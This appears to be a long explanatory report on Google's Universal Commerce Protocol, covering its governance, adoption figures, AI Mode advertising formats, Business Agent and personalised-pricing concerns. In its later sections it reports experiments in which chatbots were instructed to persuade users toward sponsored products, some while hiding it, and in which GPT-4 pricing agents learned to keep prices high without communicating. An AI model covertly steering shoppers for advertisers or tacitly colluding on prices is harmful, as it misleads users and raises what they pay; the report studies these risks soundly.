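- Anyone may build a shop or an agent that uses it.
- Outsiders share in decisions about it.
- Any shop that uses it may sell through the leading assistants.

Anyone may read, copy and use UCP. Outsiders can propose changes, but Google and Shopify have the most control over which ones are accepted. Using UCP does not give a shop the right to sell through Gemini or any other assistant.

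### What the licence allows

UCP is open source under the Apache License 2.0, according to the introduction to its code. This common software licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the work without asking or paying, as long as they keep the legal notices and mark the files they change. Contributors also license any of their patents that their contributions rely on. Without this patent licence, a shop could adopt UCP and then face a patent claim from a company that had helped write it.

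The maintainers cannot withdraw the licence from versions already published, though later versions could carry a different one. In March a contributor with the username nearlyforget (2026) proposed giving the Governing Council, the project's highest body, control of the licence file.

A company that disagrees with the maintainers may copy UCP and develop its own version, called a fork. The licence doesn't cover trademarks, so the company would have to give its version another name. It would also have to rename every capability it changed, because agents accept a `dev.ucp` capability only if its schema comes from the ucp.dev domain. Existing shops and agents would not recognise the new names until their developers added them.

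### Who may build on it

UCP does not require agents to register before they contact a shop, but the shop may refuse them. A shop can accept only platforms it already knows and still follow the standard, so many shops may reject a new agent.

UCP Checker, which tests shops' profiles, reported the first extensions under companies' own domain names on live sites in *The State of Agentic Commerce May 2026* (2026). Two stores had a loyalty extension from the consultancy PwC, and one store had functions for booking appointments. UCP Checker thinks these extensions were almost certainly the suppliers' own trials. An extension that becomes popular can later become part of the standard.

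### Who decides what changes

Two bodies run the project. The Tech Council approves technical changes, and the Governing Council owns the project's assets and can overrule the Tech Council. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Governance* document, as of April 2026, gives Google and Shopify permanent seats on both councils.

| | Tech Council | Governing Council |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 votes | 1 vote, plus a proxy vote for the open seat in the first year |
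| Shopify | 4 votes | 1 vote |
| Other companies | 8 companies with 1 vote each | 1 seat, open in the first year |

*UCP Tech Council Expands*, an article by UCP Checker, lists the votes of the other companies on the Tech Council. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined on 24 April. PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* (2026) counts Etsy, Target and Wayfair among the founders, but only Google and Shopify have permanent seats. The PPC Land article says the new members brought the council to "ten of a possible sixteen seats", but UCP Checker's list shows that ten companies fill all sixteen.

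The April rules provided for twelve seats, eight of them for Google and Shopify, so the two companies could together pass any technical change. The expansion to sixteen seats left them with exactly half the votes. If every member votes, they now need one of the other eight companies to pass a change, but together they can still block any change.

Elected members serve six-month terms and can stand again. In one version of *Governance*, the whole Tech Council elects them for their technical contributions, but in another, only the council's founding members vote. Shops that use the protocol have no vote in either version.

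Google is in a stronger position on the Governing Council, where its own vote and the proxy give it two of the three votes in the first year. A simple majority there can veto a Tech Council decision or remove a Tech Council member, so on paper Google could do either alone. Shopify may have some protection, because every Governing Council member, or a representative, must be present for a decision on an incompatible new version. The stated purpose of the proxy is to speed up early growth.

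The route a proposal takes depends on its importance:

| Proposal | How it passes |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes and documentation | After one working day, if nobody objects |
| Ordinary improvements | After five working days, if a maintainer supports them and nobody objects |
| Ordinary improvements that someone opposes | A maintainer decides if the two sides cannot agree |
| New capabilities and changes to the core | The Tech Council votes on a written proposal |
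| Incompatible new versions | The Governing Council votes |

The written proposal has to explain the design, the risks and how to test it. Once the Tech Council votes to take it further, at least one maintainer and one council member must approve the finished design.

Outsiders can follow much of this work. The Tech Council should publish its minutes within a week, though it may edit them. The Governing Council publishes only quarterly summaries. According to its minutes from March and April, the Tech Council spent the most time on identity linking, and it limited the loyalty extension to basic cases so that the extension could ship sooner.

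### Whether shoppers and small shops have a voice

No consumer group or small merchant has a seat on either council. Anyone who signs a contributor agreement can propose a change, so a consumer group could suggest stricter rules on what a consent screen must show. The group would need someone with the time and technical knowledge to argue for the change, and companies would then vote on it. Warren raised her concerns about the consent screen outside this process, in a letter to Google's chief executive.

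Under the rules, members are supposed to be "agnostic to interests of the companies they represent". That is difficult for engineers whose employers pay for their work on the standard. Shopify and Etsy know what small sellers need and profit when those sellers sell more, but they also charge them fees, so they have less reason to support a change that would help a merchant leave. UCP Checker also reports a complaint in two German trade publications that European and Asian companies have no role on the council.

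The printing industry's attempt to add to UCP is a test of how much influence outsiders have over the standard. UCP assumes products with fixed prices, but a print shop has to price each job, receive the customer's file and check that it will print properly. In May, three European printing organisations began drafting a print section for the standard, and associations from North America and elsewhere have joined them. They planned to submit it in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to WhatTheyThink's *Google's UCP for Print* (2026). The European industry has about 110,000 companies and 550,000 employees, an average of five per company, so the associations represent many very small businesses.

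Under the rules, three or more organisations can ask the Governing Council to set up a working group for their field. The Tech Council, which has no printing company on it, must still approve what the group produces. If the Tech Council refuses, printing companies can publish the same functions under their own domain, but they would have to persuade each assistant's developer to support those functions. Hotels and food delivery had an easier start. UCP's website lists Google, Hilton, Marriott and Booking.com among the companies developing the hotel section, and Google, DoorDash and Uber Eats among those working on food.

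### When a shop does everything right and Google does not select it

Suppose a small American lamp shop implements UCP correctly. Its profile is valid, its prices are correct and its checkout works in every test. The shop then fills in Google's interest form and gets no reply.

The shop is fully part of the open protocol. Any agent can find its profile, and any agent it accepts can order a lamp. But nobody can buy one through the checkout in AI Mode or Gemini until Google selects the shop. The technical work comes before the application, as Rijo noted, so the shop has already paid for that work when it learns whether Google will select it.

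On the form as it stood in April, Google doesn't explain how it chooses. It asks how many offers the shop has in Merchant Center and whether the shop works with a Google sales representative. These questions may only help Google plan the work, but a small shop could reasonably worry that they favour large advertisers.

Google has a fair reason to be selective during an early access programme, because a faulty checkout could charge shoppers the wrong amount or lose their orders. The lamp shop may get in later, since Google has described its simpler onboarding process as a way to bring in "more retailers of all sizes", according to Search Engine Journal. Even then, the shop would need Google's approval to join, and nothing in UCP would stop Google from removing it.

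The same is true of every assistant. UCP defines how a platform and a shop communicate once both want to, and it doesn't require either to deal with the other. OpenAI's standard was also open, but merchants had to apply to sell through Instant Checkout.

### How many shops use UCP

The most quoted count of websites that have implemented UCP is 26. It comes from Originality.ai, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text, and PPC Land's *Only 26 sites have implemented UCP* (2026) reported it on 21 May. Nine days earlier, UCP Checker had counted 5,294 shops with valid UCP profiles.

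The methods probably explain most of the difference. Originality.ai searched more than three million sites for the path `/.well-known/ucp` with PublicWWW, a search engine for the code of web pages. The path is standard, so a shop doesn't need to mention it on its pages for agents to find its profile, and a search of page code can easily miss a working profile. UCP Checker requests the file directly from each shop. Lumar's *UCP profile* reports a later, smaller check.

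| Who counted | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | February to May 2026 | Searched for the path with PublicWWW | 26 sites |
| UCP Checker | 12 May 2026 | Requested the file from 5,892 known domains | 5,294 valid profiles, 99% of them on Shopify |
| Lumar | 15 September 2026 | Checked well-known brands | 11 working profiles named, all on Shopify |

UCP Checker's figure is better evidence that thousands of shops had a profile, but it doesn't measure the share of all shops. UCP Checker explained after its first month that it finds shops through a crawler, manual submissions and a browser extension that checks the shops its users visit. Its report *The State of Agentic Commerce April 2026* (2026) gives a count of 4,014 for 17 April, which then grew by about a third in under four weeks. UCP Checker attributes most of that growth to its faster crawler, which found shops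 that already had profiles.

These counts are now out of date. Lumar reports that Shopify switched UCP on for every store in June, so millions of shops probably have a profile. Shopify made this decision for its merchants, many of whom may not know they have one. Outside Shopify, UCP Checker found only 53 valid profiles in May. Of the 642 shops it tracked that use their own or custom-built software, 45 had a profile. Gillham, Originality.ai's founder, warns in *UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol), Agentic Commerce Adoption* that small businesses may come to depend on a few large platforms to handle UCP for them.

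A valid profile also doesn't guarantee that an agent can buy anything. In 1,252 test sessions on UCP Checker's testing service, AI models reached a checkout 475 times, or 38%. A common problem was that the agent specified a size or colour in a form the shop's cart rejected. Developers use the service to look for faults, so ordinary shoppers might do better.

Lumar found no profile at Target, Walmart, Wayfair or Etsy, although all four helped develop UCP and several of them sell through Google's checkout. Retailers give Google the address of their profile, so they may keep it somewhere other than the standard path. Google can then use it, but another company's agent would not have the address. In practice, these retailers may be using an open protocol as a private connection to Google.

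Google prefers to cite the work on the standard itself. Handa's September slides list more than 112 contributors, 500 proposed changes and 56,000 lines of code since January. These figures show that the project is active, but they don't measure how many shops take part, since one engineer can submit dozens of changes and many shops may submit none. They also don't show how many of the contributors work for Google or Shopify, or how many of their proposals were accepted.

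### Does an open standard limit Google's power?

The best argument that the standard is open begins with Google's decision not to build a private checkout that worked only with its own assistant. A retailer can reuse much of its work for Google with Microsoft or a new company, which makes Google easier to leave. Google also has only four of the sixteen votes on the Tech Council. If it used its position on the Governing Council to favour itself, Amazon, Microsoft and Shopify could legally take the text and continue without it. They have the engineers to do this, and Shopify has a strong interest in keeping several assistants in business. The threat of a fork may restrain Google even if nobody carries it out.

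The opposing argument is that Google's power comes from controlling its assistant, not the message format. Google decides which products the assistant shows, which shops get a buy button and which wallet shoppers use there, and the councils have no vote on any of this. A fork of the protocol would not help the lamp shop either, because Google's shoppers would still be using Google's assistant. Every shop that adopts UCP also makes that assistant more useful, even if the shop adopted it to reach shoppers elsewhere.

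Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of power. The licence and the other council members make it hard for Google to use the protocol against its rivals, but they do little for a retailer that depends on Google for customers. That retailer gains bargaining power only if other assistants bring it enough sales to let it refuse Google's terms, and no retailer appears to have published figures showing that they do.

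## Direct Offers and Business Agent

Google launched two other products alongside UCP in January: Direct Offers, its discount adverts in AI Mode, and Business Agent, its chat for retailers in Search. Neither is part of the protocol, and a shop can implement all of UCP without using either. The Direct Offers pilot began before anyone could buy through Google's UCP checkout.

Srinivasan presented them together as ways to help retailers reach people who are ready to buy. Business Agent answers questions about a product, Direct Offers gives the shopper a reason to buy it now, and the checkout takes the order. Google also has a commercial reason to develop adverts alongside a checkout. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors on 28 October that AI Mode earned less than ordinary search and that it would show adverts there to "more users and more queries", according to Rijo (2026), in *Google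 AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*.

Direct Offers drew its offers from retailers' Merchant Center data and promotion codes, and Google didn't announce a link to the UCP checkout until May, though Search Engine Journal's *PPC Pulse* had suggested in January that Direct Offers was a visible layer built on UCP.

### How a discount reaches the shopper

In Google's example, someone who hosts many dinner parties asks AI Mode for a stylish dining-room rug that is easy to clean. AI Mode finds suitable rugs, and one of the retailers offers a special discount, which appears with the label "Sponsored deal". Control over the steps is split:

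| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Setting the discount, such as 20% off, in the ad campaign | The retailer |
| Finding rugs that suit the question | Google |
| Deciding whether and when to show the discount | Google |
| Labelling the offer | Google |
| Taking the offer or ignoring it | The shopper |

Google has disclosed little about how it recognises a shopper who is ready to buy. Ginny Marvin, who speaks for Google Ads to advertisers, named "shopper intent and market context" as the signals, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Direct Offers Ads & Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026). CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered 'Direct Offers' for retailers* adds that the Gemini 3 model uses signals from shoppers' conversations and clicks. The dinner parties and the need for easy cleaning could therefore both count, but these descriptions do not establish whether earlier searches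 also count or how Google weighs the signals.

Marvin also compared the format to "a salesperson negotiating a deal on your behalf". She was addressing advertisers, so the salesperson in her comparison works for the retailer. The process Google describes involves no negotiation, since the shopper cannot ask for 25%. Two people who want the same rug may get different offers if Google judges that only one of them needs a discount. Google says that retailers cannot use the format to raise prices.

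### How the format has changed

The first pilot partners were the pet-supplies chain Petco, e.l.f. Cosmetics, the luggage maker Samsonite, Rugs USA and some Shopify merchants. By May Google was also naming Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal. The format itself changed more than the list of partners:

| | January 2026 | Changes announced in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the offer appears | In a view of one product | Also in AI Mode's answer, beside other products |
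| What a retailer can offer | Discounts | Also giveaways, local coupons and bundles |
| Who puts the deal together | The retailer | Gemini, from products and limits the retailer supplies |
| How the shopper buys | No UCP checkout in the offer | UCP native checkout, for retailers that have it |
| Who can advertise | Retailers | Travel companies such as Booking and Expedia, "soon" |

The checkout was probably not yet available on 20 May, though Google's two announcements that day are inconsistent. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) states that Google has added the checkout, but under a heading for features that are "coming soon". Google also used the word "soon" in its UCP announcement.

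The bundles also weaken Marvin's assurance to advertisers in January that the AI would never "invent" a deal and would rely strictly on the product data and codes they had uploaded. A retailer now approves the products and the maximum discount, for instance for a rug and a non-slip pad, and Gemini combines them for a particular search, so a shopper may see the exact deal before the retailer does.

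Google's *Direct Offers* page describes a value limit that advertisers can set to avoid overspending. In October, Google was testing another way to set up these promotions, a Direct Offer "asset" in Google Ads, according to *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions* (Adegbola, 2026). An asset is a component that an advertiser adds to a campaign, such as a picture or a line of text.

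### What retailers pay, and what they get

Advertisers in the pilot pay for each click, according to CEW UK. They also pay for the discount, which is often the larger sum. In an invented example, a shop makes $150 on a $300 rug, offers 20% off and pays $2 a click, and one click in 20 leads to a purchase. Each sale then costs the shop $60 in discount and $40 in clicks. The shop earns $50 from a buyer who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but loses $100 on a buyer who would have paid full price without the advert. The offer increases the shop's profit only if more than two thirds of the buyers would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

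Google's AI is supposed to find those extra buyers, but Google does not appear to have published any results for Direct Offers, including sales, click rates or a comparison with shoppers who saw no offer. Its May announcement instead cites a survey it commissioned from Ipsos, in which 75% of people reported making faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. The survey covered 13,189 online shoppers who already used Google's AI features for shopping, and it did not measure the effect of a discount.

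Advertisers asked for such data from the start. *PPC Pulse* quotes one who asked what reports they would get and another who asked whether the system could take profit margins and stock into account. The value limit partly meets the second request by capping spending, but it does not steer discounts towards high-margin products.

CX Network's *Google launches suite of agentic commerce tools for customers and retailers* objects that such offers teach shoppers to wait for a discount, cut into margins and undermine loyalty schemes, whose members exchange data for special prices. Any promotion carries this risk, though it may be smaller with Direct Offers because shoppers cannot count on seeing one. Still, those who discover that hesitating brings a discount will have a reason to do it again.

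### How Google labels adverts in AI Mode

Direct Offers is one of several kinds of advert in AI Mode, and some of the others are harder to tell apart from the assistant's advice than a "Sponsored deal". In November a consultant posted screenshots of an answer about golf shoes. A block labelled "Sponsored" appeared below the answer. Rijo noted that its heading, which suggested where the shopper could find such shoes nearby, sounded like the assistant. Only two of the four shoes showed a location.

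On 28 October Google announced "multiturn" adverts for the United States, which appear below answers to follow-up questions. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google extended adverts in AI Mode to ten more countries on the same day, including Australia, Canada and India. Schwartz tested the multiturn format on 6 November by asking which foldable phone to buy and then whether the phone needed a case. Each answer had four sponsored products below it, with one label for the whole block. Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 8 appeared twice at $1,599.99, once among the assistant's suggestions and once as an advert.

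Advertisers cannot opt out of AI Mode separately or see how an advert performs at each turn of a conversation, according to *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026).

In these examples the adverts at least stood apart from the answer. In May, Google began testing two formats that combine them more closely. A Highlighted Answer is an advert that appears inside AI Mode's list of recommendations, for example among the best language apps for a trip. In a Conversational Discovery ad, Gemini writes text for each search in response to the shopper's question. Both formats carry a "Sponsored" label and an explanation of the product, written by Gemini, that Google calls "independent". It is hard to accept that the explanation is independent without knowing what instructions Gemini receives. For a similar format in ordinary search, Google tells advertisers that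 Gemini will write an explainer "highlighting why your product may be the right choice", which is sales copy even if every statement in it is true.

### How Business Agent works

Business Agent grew out of a feature that Google introduced in 2025 on retailers' brand profiles in the United States, Canada, Australia and India. That feature answered questions using the product and brand information in Merchant Center. Business Agent can also draw on the retailer's website. Lowe's, Michaels, Poshmark and Reebok were among the first to use it.

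A shopper who searches for the brand can click "Ask" and type questions, which Gemini answers. Google's examples include whether a pair of shoes runs true to size and how many boxes of tiles a 20-square-foot kitchen wall needs. The second question requires arithmetic as well as product data. According to Google's *Get started with Business Agent*, a retailer can customise the tone of voice, welcome message, suggested questions, colours and customer support contact.

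The rest of the plan is late. In January Google promised that "in the coming months" retailers would be able to train the agent on their own data, see what customers asked, offer related products and sell directly in the chat. In October the help page still listed training, performance data and checkout as "coming soon", so Business Agent could advise a shopper on tiles but could not complete the sale.

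In May, Google announced Business Agent for Leads, which puts a chat inside an advert. A student comparing universities, for example, can question one of them without filling in a form. OpenAI also uses the name Business Agents for the seller-side chats it launched in ChatGPT in November. *ChatGPT is adding verified 'Business Agents' to help you shop more effectively* (Moore, 2026) describes them as verified.

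### Asking a seller's agent about a rival

A shopper on Google may now meet an adviser, a seller's representative and an advert in the same session:

| | An assistant that advises the shopper | An agent that speaks for the seller | A paid placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AI Mode | Business Agent | Direct Offers |
| Whose interest it should serve | The shopper's | The retailer's | The advertiser's |
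| What it draws on | Products from many sellers | One retailer's data and website | The advertiser's offer and products |
| What a shopper can reasonably expect | A fair comparison | Accurate facts about the retailer's own goods | A clear label and a genuine offer |

Suppose a runner asks Reebok's Business Agent whether a rival's shoe is better for a marathon. The sources Google lists for the agent contain Reebok's products, so it can give the weight and cushioning of Reebok's shoe but has no comparable data on the other one. Gemini's training data may include some information about the rival, but it could be out of date. Google's help page has no rule for such questions. A good answer would describe Reebok's shoe accurately and state that the agent cannot make a fair comparison. If the agent simply declared Reebok's shoe the winner, the runner should give that answer about as much weight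 as the same claim from a salesperson in a Reebok shop.

If the runner asks AI Mode the same question, it can draw on data about both shoes and should compare them on their merits. An advert for either shoe may then appear below the answer. A company paid for that placement, so the advert isn't evidence of which shoe is better.

The distinction is clear in principle but harder to see on screen, because Gemini writes the text in all three places. Until a retailer customises its Business Agent, shoppers see a standard version with Google's branding. They might well take it for a neutral Google assistant, although it answers from the seller's information. An agent with Reebok's name and colours would be easier to recognise as Reebok's.

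### Whether people notice or resist adverts in a chat

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey in which 31 of 48 people called adverts in chatbot answers unacceptable and two called them acceptable. The sample is tiny, and people who dislike adverts may still not recognise them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment with older OpenAI models. Depending on the version they used, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the chatbot's answers, but fewer realised that these were adverts. About half of those shown a "sponsored" icon did not notice it.

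The best evidence on actual choices comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time. About 400 people took part in each condition:

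| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

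The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

The large effect came from the instruction to persuade, since moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself. The chatbots wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others and tended to add caveats about its competitors. These caveats predicted the final choice better than praise for the sponsored book did. The experiment did not vary the tactics separately, however, so it cannot prove that the caveats caused the choice.

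The label's effect is uncertain. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without the label and 55.5% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the published margins of error are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 12 points. Even with a 12-point reduction, nearly half of the readers would have chosen a sponsored book despite the warning. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, which adds to the uncertainty.

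Participants did not seem to regret their choices much. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of participants in each condition kept the book, and the differences between conditions were not significant. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept their book was about 5 percentage points lower after participants learned which books were sponsored. However, people may be easily satisfied with an inexpensive novel, so these results don't show how they would react to a poor choice of a more expensive product, such as a refrigerator.

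Google has described a Direct Offer as a labelled discount beside other products. In that form, it resembles the chatbot with neutral descriptions more than the one that persuades, except that a real discount gives people an additional reason to choose the product. The formats in which Gemini explains the advertised product are closer to the persuasion conditions. How close depends on Gemini's instructions, and especially on whether it describes competing products less favourably.

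Telling people beforehand that a chatbot intends to persuade them may work better than a label on the product. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots that argued about public policy and found that this disclosure reduced their influence. Of the 497 people who received it, 79% remembered it afterwards, compared with 98% of those who saw only a label identifying the chatbot as an AI. Salvi and colleagues also warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, but the warning had no clear effect, so the difference may lie in the wording or the subject. People may be more guarded in a political argument than when they ask for a book recommendation.

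## Whether agent shopping raises prices

On the day Google announced UCP, Lindsay Owens warned on X that Google planned to analyse people's chats to overcharge them. Owens runs Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank that campaigns for consumers. Google replied within two days that her claims about prices were inaccurate. Part of the dispute is about words, because people easily confuse "upselling" with several ways of charging different prices.

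### Five practices and what they change

Suppose a shop sells a suitcase for $100:

| Practice | Example | Do people pay different prices for the same suitcase at the same moment? |
|---|---|---|
| Upselling | Someone who asks about the $100 suitcase also sees one for $160 | No |
| Dynamic pricing | The price rises to $115 for everyone before a holiday | No |
| Member price | Anyone who joins the loyalty scheme pays $90 | Yes, under a rule that shoppers can read |
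| Targeted discount | The shop offers $90 to people it selects | Yes |
| Personalised pricing | A shopper whose data suggest they will pay more sees $115 | Yes |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition, defines personalised pricing narrowly as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. More broadly, the term can mean charging people different prices based on data about them, which includes many targeted discounts. A shop that charges $110 and takes $11 off for some people ends up with the same prices as one that charges $99 and adds $11 for the rest.

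### Owens's argument

Owens reasoned roughly as follows:

1. UCP's roadmap lists upsells "based on user context".
2. Google holds people's searches and their conversations with Gemini.
3. Retailers earn more if they charge each person as much as that person will bear.
4. Therefore, shoppers will pay too much.

She is right about the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Roadmap*, which in May still listed "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context". It also said the list was not a commitment to deliver anything, and it does not define "user context".

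Google has the data, but the retailer sets the price in a UCP checkout. The second premise matters only if the data, or something inferred from them, affect what the retailer charges. A budget passed to the retailer in UCP's context fields could affect the price.

The third premise is true of a shop with no close rivals, but a shop that charges $115 for a suitcase sold elsewhere for $100 may lose the sale.

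Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because an upsell offers the shopper a different product without changing the price of either one. Owens was more careful in another post, where she wrote that UCP "could create the ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze". She later told a critic that she was thinking of its "proposed eventual capabilities", according to PPC Land. Her argument works better as a warning about what companies could build than as a description of what Google launched.

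### Google's reply

Google said in its post on X that upselling means showing people additional premium products, and that "the choice is always with the user". It also said that merchants may not show higher prices on Google than on their own sites, and that Direct Offers can lower a price or add something such as free delivery, but cannot raise a price. A spokesperson added that Business Agent cannot use data about individuals to change a retailer's prices, according to Storyboard18.

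Google is right about what upselling means, but a shopper can still overspend when every price is the same for everyone. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) reports an FTC example in which a company profiles a shopper as a new parent and shows them higher-priced baby thermometers on the first page of results. The thermometers' prices haven't changed, but the parent will probably spend more. The parent has a real choice only if the cheaper thermometers are easy to find.

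### How a shop could keep Google's rule and still charge people different prices

Suppose the shop raises the suitcase from $100 to $110 on its own site and offers some shoppers on Google 10% off. Those shoppers pay $99, and everyone else pays $110. The price on Google is never higher than the price on the site, and the offer only lowers it, so the shop breaks none of the rules Google cited. But different people pay different prices, and the average is above the old $100 unless at least 10 of every 11 buyers get the discount.

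Whether this is worth doing depends on who gets the offer. In an invented example, each suitcase costs the shop $70. Of 100 interested shoppers, 60 would pay up to $110 and 40 would pay no more than $100. Leaving out advertising costs, the shop's options are:

| What the shop charges | Suitcases sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to everyone | 100 | $3,000 |
| $110 to everyone | 60 | $2,400 |
| $110, with $99 for a random half of the shoppers | 80 | $2,650 |
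| $110, with $99 for only the 40 who would not pay more | 100 | $3,560 |

Random discounts leave the shop worse off than a single price of $100. In this example, discounts based on a guess leave it better off only if the guess is right for about seven shoppers in ten. A conversation in which a shopper complains that every suitcase costs too much would help with that guess. Google decides who sees a Direct Offer, so the retailer could benefit from such data without receiving it.

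This also requires that the 60 shoppers who pay $110 find neither the discount nor a rival selling the suitcase for $100. No public evidence shows that a retailer has done this through Google. The example shows only that Google's rule would not prevent it, because the rule compares prices on Google with prices on the shop's site and does not compare what different shoppers pay.

### A merchant policy outside the protocol

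Google's price rule is a condition of selling on Google. UCP has no such rule, so another company could build an assistant on UCP and let shops charge more there than on their own sites. UCP recommends, but does not require, that the prices in a shop's product data match those at checkout. It does require checkout software to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. A shop can meet this requirement and still use a shopper's loyalty status or location as inputs.

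The rule may also affect prices outside Google. A shop that charges $95 on its own site to reward people for buying directly can charge no more than $95 on Google. If Google charged the shop $5 per sale, the shop could not add that $5 to the Google price alone. It would have to accept a lower profit or raise the price on its own site too. Google has not said what retailers pay, if anything, so this is only a risk for now.

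### Warren's letter to Google

Senator Warren raised many of these concerns in her 3 February letter to Pichai. She worried that Google could use health or financial information from searches and chats to persuade vulnerable people to spend more, and that retailers' agents would use such data to find the highest price each person was likely to pay.

Her 12 questions were more precise than her accusations. She asked whether Google or its partners would use people's data to show them different prices, how shoppers would know when Gemini was suggesting a product to upsell them, and how they could opt out. She also asked whether Google's contracts require retailers to charge the same prices on their own sites as on Google, which is relevant to the $95 case above.

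Warren also wrote that Google "has admitted" it will use sensitive data to help retailers upsell, citing Google's reply to Owens. In the passages of that reply that PPC Land quotes, Google defends upselling as a normal retail practice and doesn't mention health or financial data, so they don't contain the admission Warren describes.

She asked for answers by 17 February. Neither she nor Google appears to have published a reply.

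### What tests of personalised prices have found

The evidence that companies can personalise prices is stronger than the evidence that ordinary shops often do it. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that grocers, clothing companies and others used outside firms to tailor online prices with data on shoppers' locations and browsing, including how long they left items in a cart. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, has criticised the report as rushed because staff relied on the outside firms instead of asking the retailers, according to Durbin's *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (2026).

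Other cases are suggestive but small. In 2025 a San Francisco news site changed its browser's location and found that some New York hotel rooms cost more for people in San Francisco than in Phoenix. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a California case about differences between its app and store prices. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) gives both examples and notes that public evidence of surveillance pricing is limited.

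Owens's own organisation, Groundwork, published a larger test with Consumer Reports in December 2025, in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries on Instacart at the same time. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. Instacart replied that it had varied prices at random and had not used personal data, and it stopped its price tests that month. The results show that people were offered different prices, but not why. To detect personalised pricing, a test would also have to vary the shoppers' histories and check whether prices changed with them.

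*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports the best experiment on the effects of personalised pricing, run with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site that sold to businesses. Dubé and Misra showed new customers randomly chosen prices, used the results to estimate what each kind of customer would pay, and then tested personalised prices on other customers. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers got a lower price, but customers as a group were worse off.

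The same result could therefore support both Owens and Google, because most people may get a discount while the rest pay enough extra to outweigh those savings. However, ZipRecruiter's customers could not easily buy the same subscription elsewhere, whereas a branded suitcase is often on sale at several shops.

Walmart and Target, which both helped develop UCP, deny personalising prices in this way. Walmart's chief executive said in September that the company does not set prices using information such as income, shopping history or willingness to pay. Target says it does not raise a customer's price because of personal information, including their address and when they shop. Target's statement is narrower because it rules out only increases, not targeted discounts.

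### Pricing software that learns not to compete

Warren also argued in her letter that UCP, by helping retailers' agents communicate, could lead to tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Such collusion would affect every shopper, including those the shops know nothing about.

Suppose two shops sell the same suitcase for $110. One cuts its price to $100, and the other's software matches the cut within minutes. The first shop has gained almost no customers and earns $10 less on each sale. If this keeps happening, software designed to maximise profit may learn that cutting prices lowers profit, and both shops stay at $110.

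*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. Two programs set prices repeatedly, saw each other's last price and learned by trial and error. They could not exchange messages, and their instructions did not mention cooperation. Their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the fully competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

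The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, more than any shop could run as experiments on its customers. The effect was also weaker with more competitors. In the main version of the simulation, profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with two sellers, but only 56% with four.

AI models may need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents running on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. They soon charged more than competing sellers would, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. This was also a simulation, with two sellers and a simple model of demand.

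The main real-market evidence comes from German petrol stations. In the working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in their pricing patterns. Where two stations competed only with each other, profit margins rose by 28% if both had adopted it and did not change if only one had. This fits tacit collusion better than a general benefit from the software, which should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. But the researchers could not observe the software, and petrol is an unusually simple product whose prices every competitor can see.

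These studies make Warren's concern about pricing software credible, but they give less support to her claim about UCP. The protocol connects a shopper's platform to a shop and does not connect two shops' pricing systems. Retailers can already watch each other's prices online. UCP might let a competitor's software track them more precisely by filling a cart and reading the total with delivery, though a shop can refuse requests from platforms it does not know.

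Competing shops could also end up with similar prices because they rely on the same company. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study* quotes a warning that sellers who use common data and algorithms raise "new competition concerns". Direct Offers partly fits this description, since one Google system decides when to show discounts from many competing retailers. Nothing public suggests that Google uses it to reduce competition between them.

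### New York's label and the newer bans

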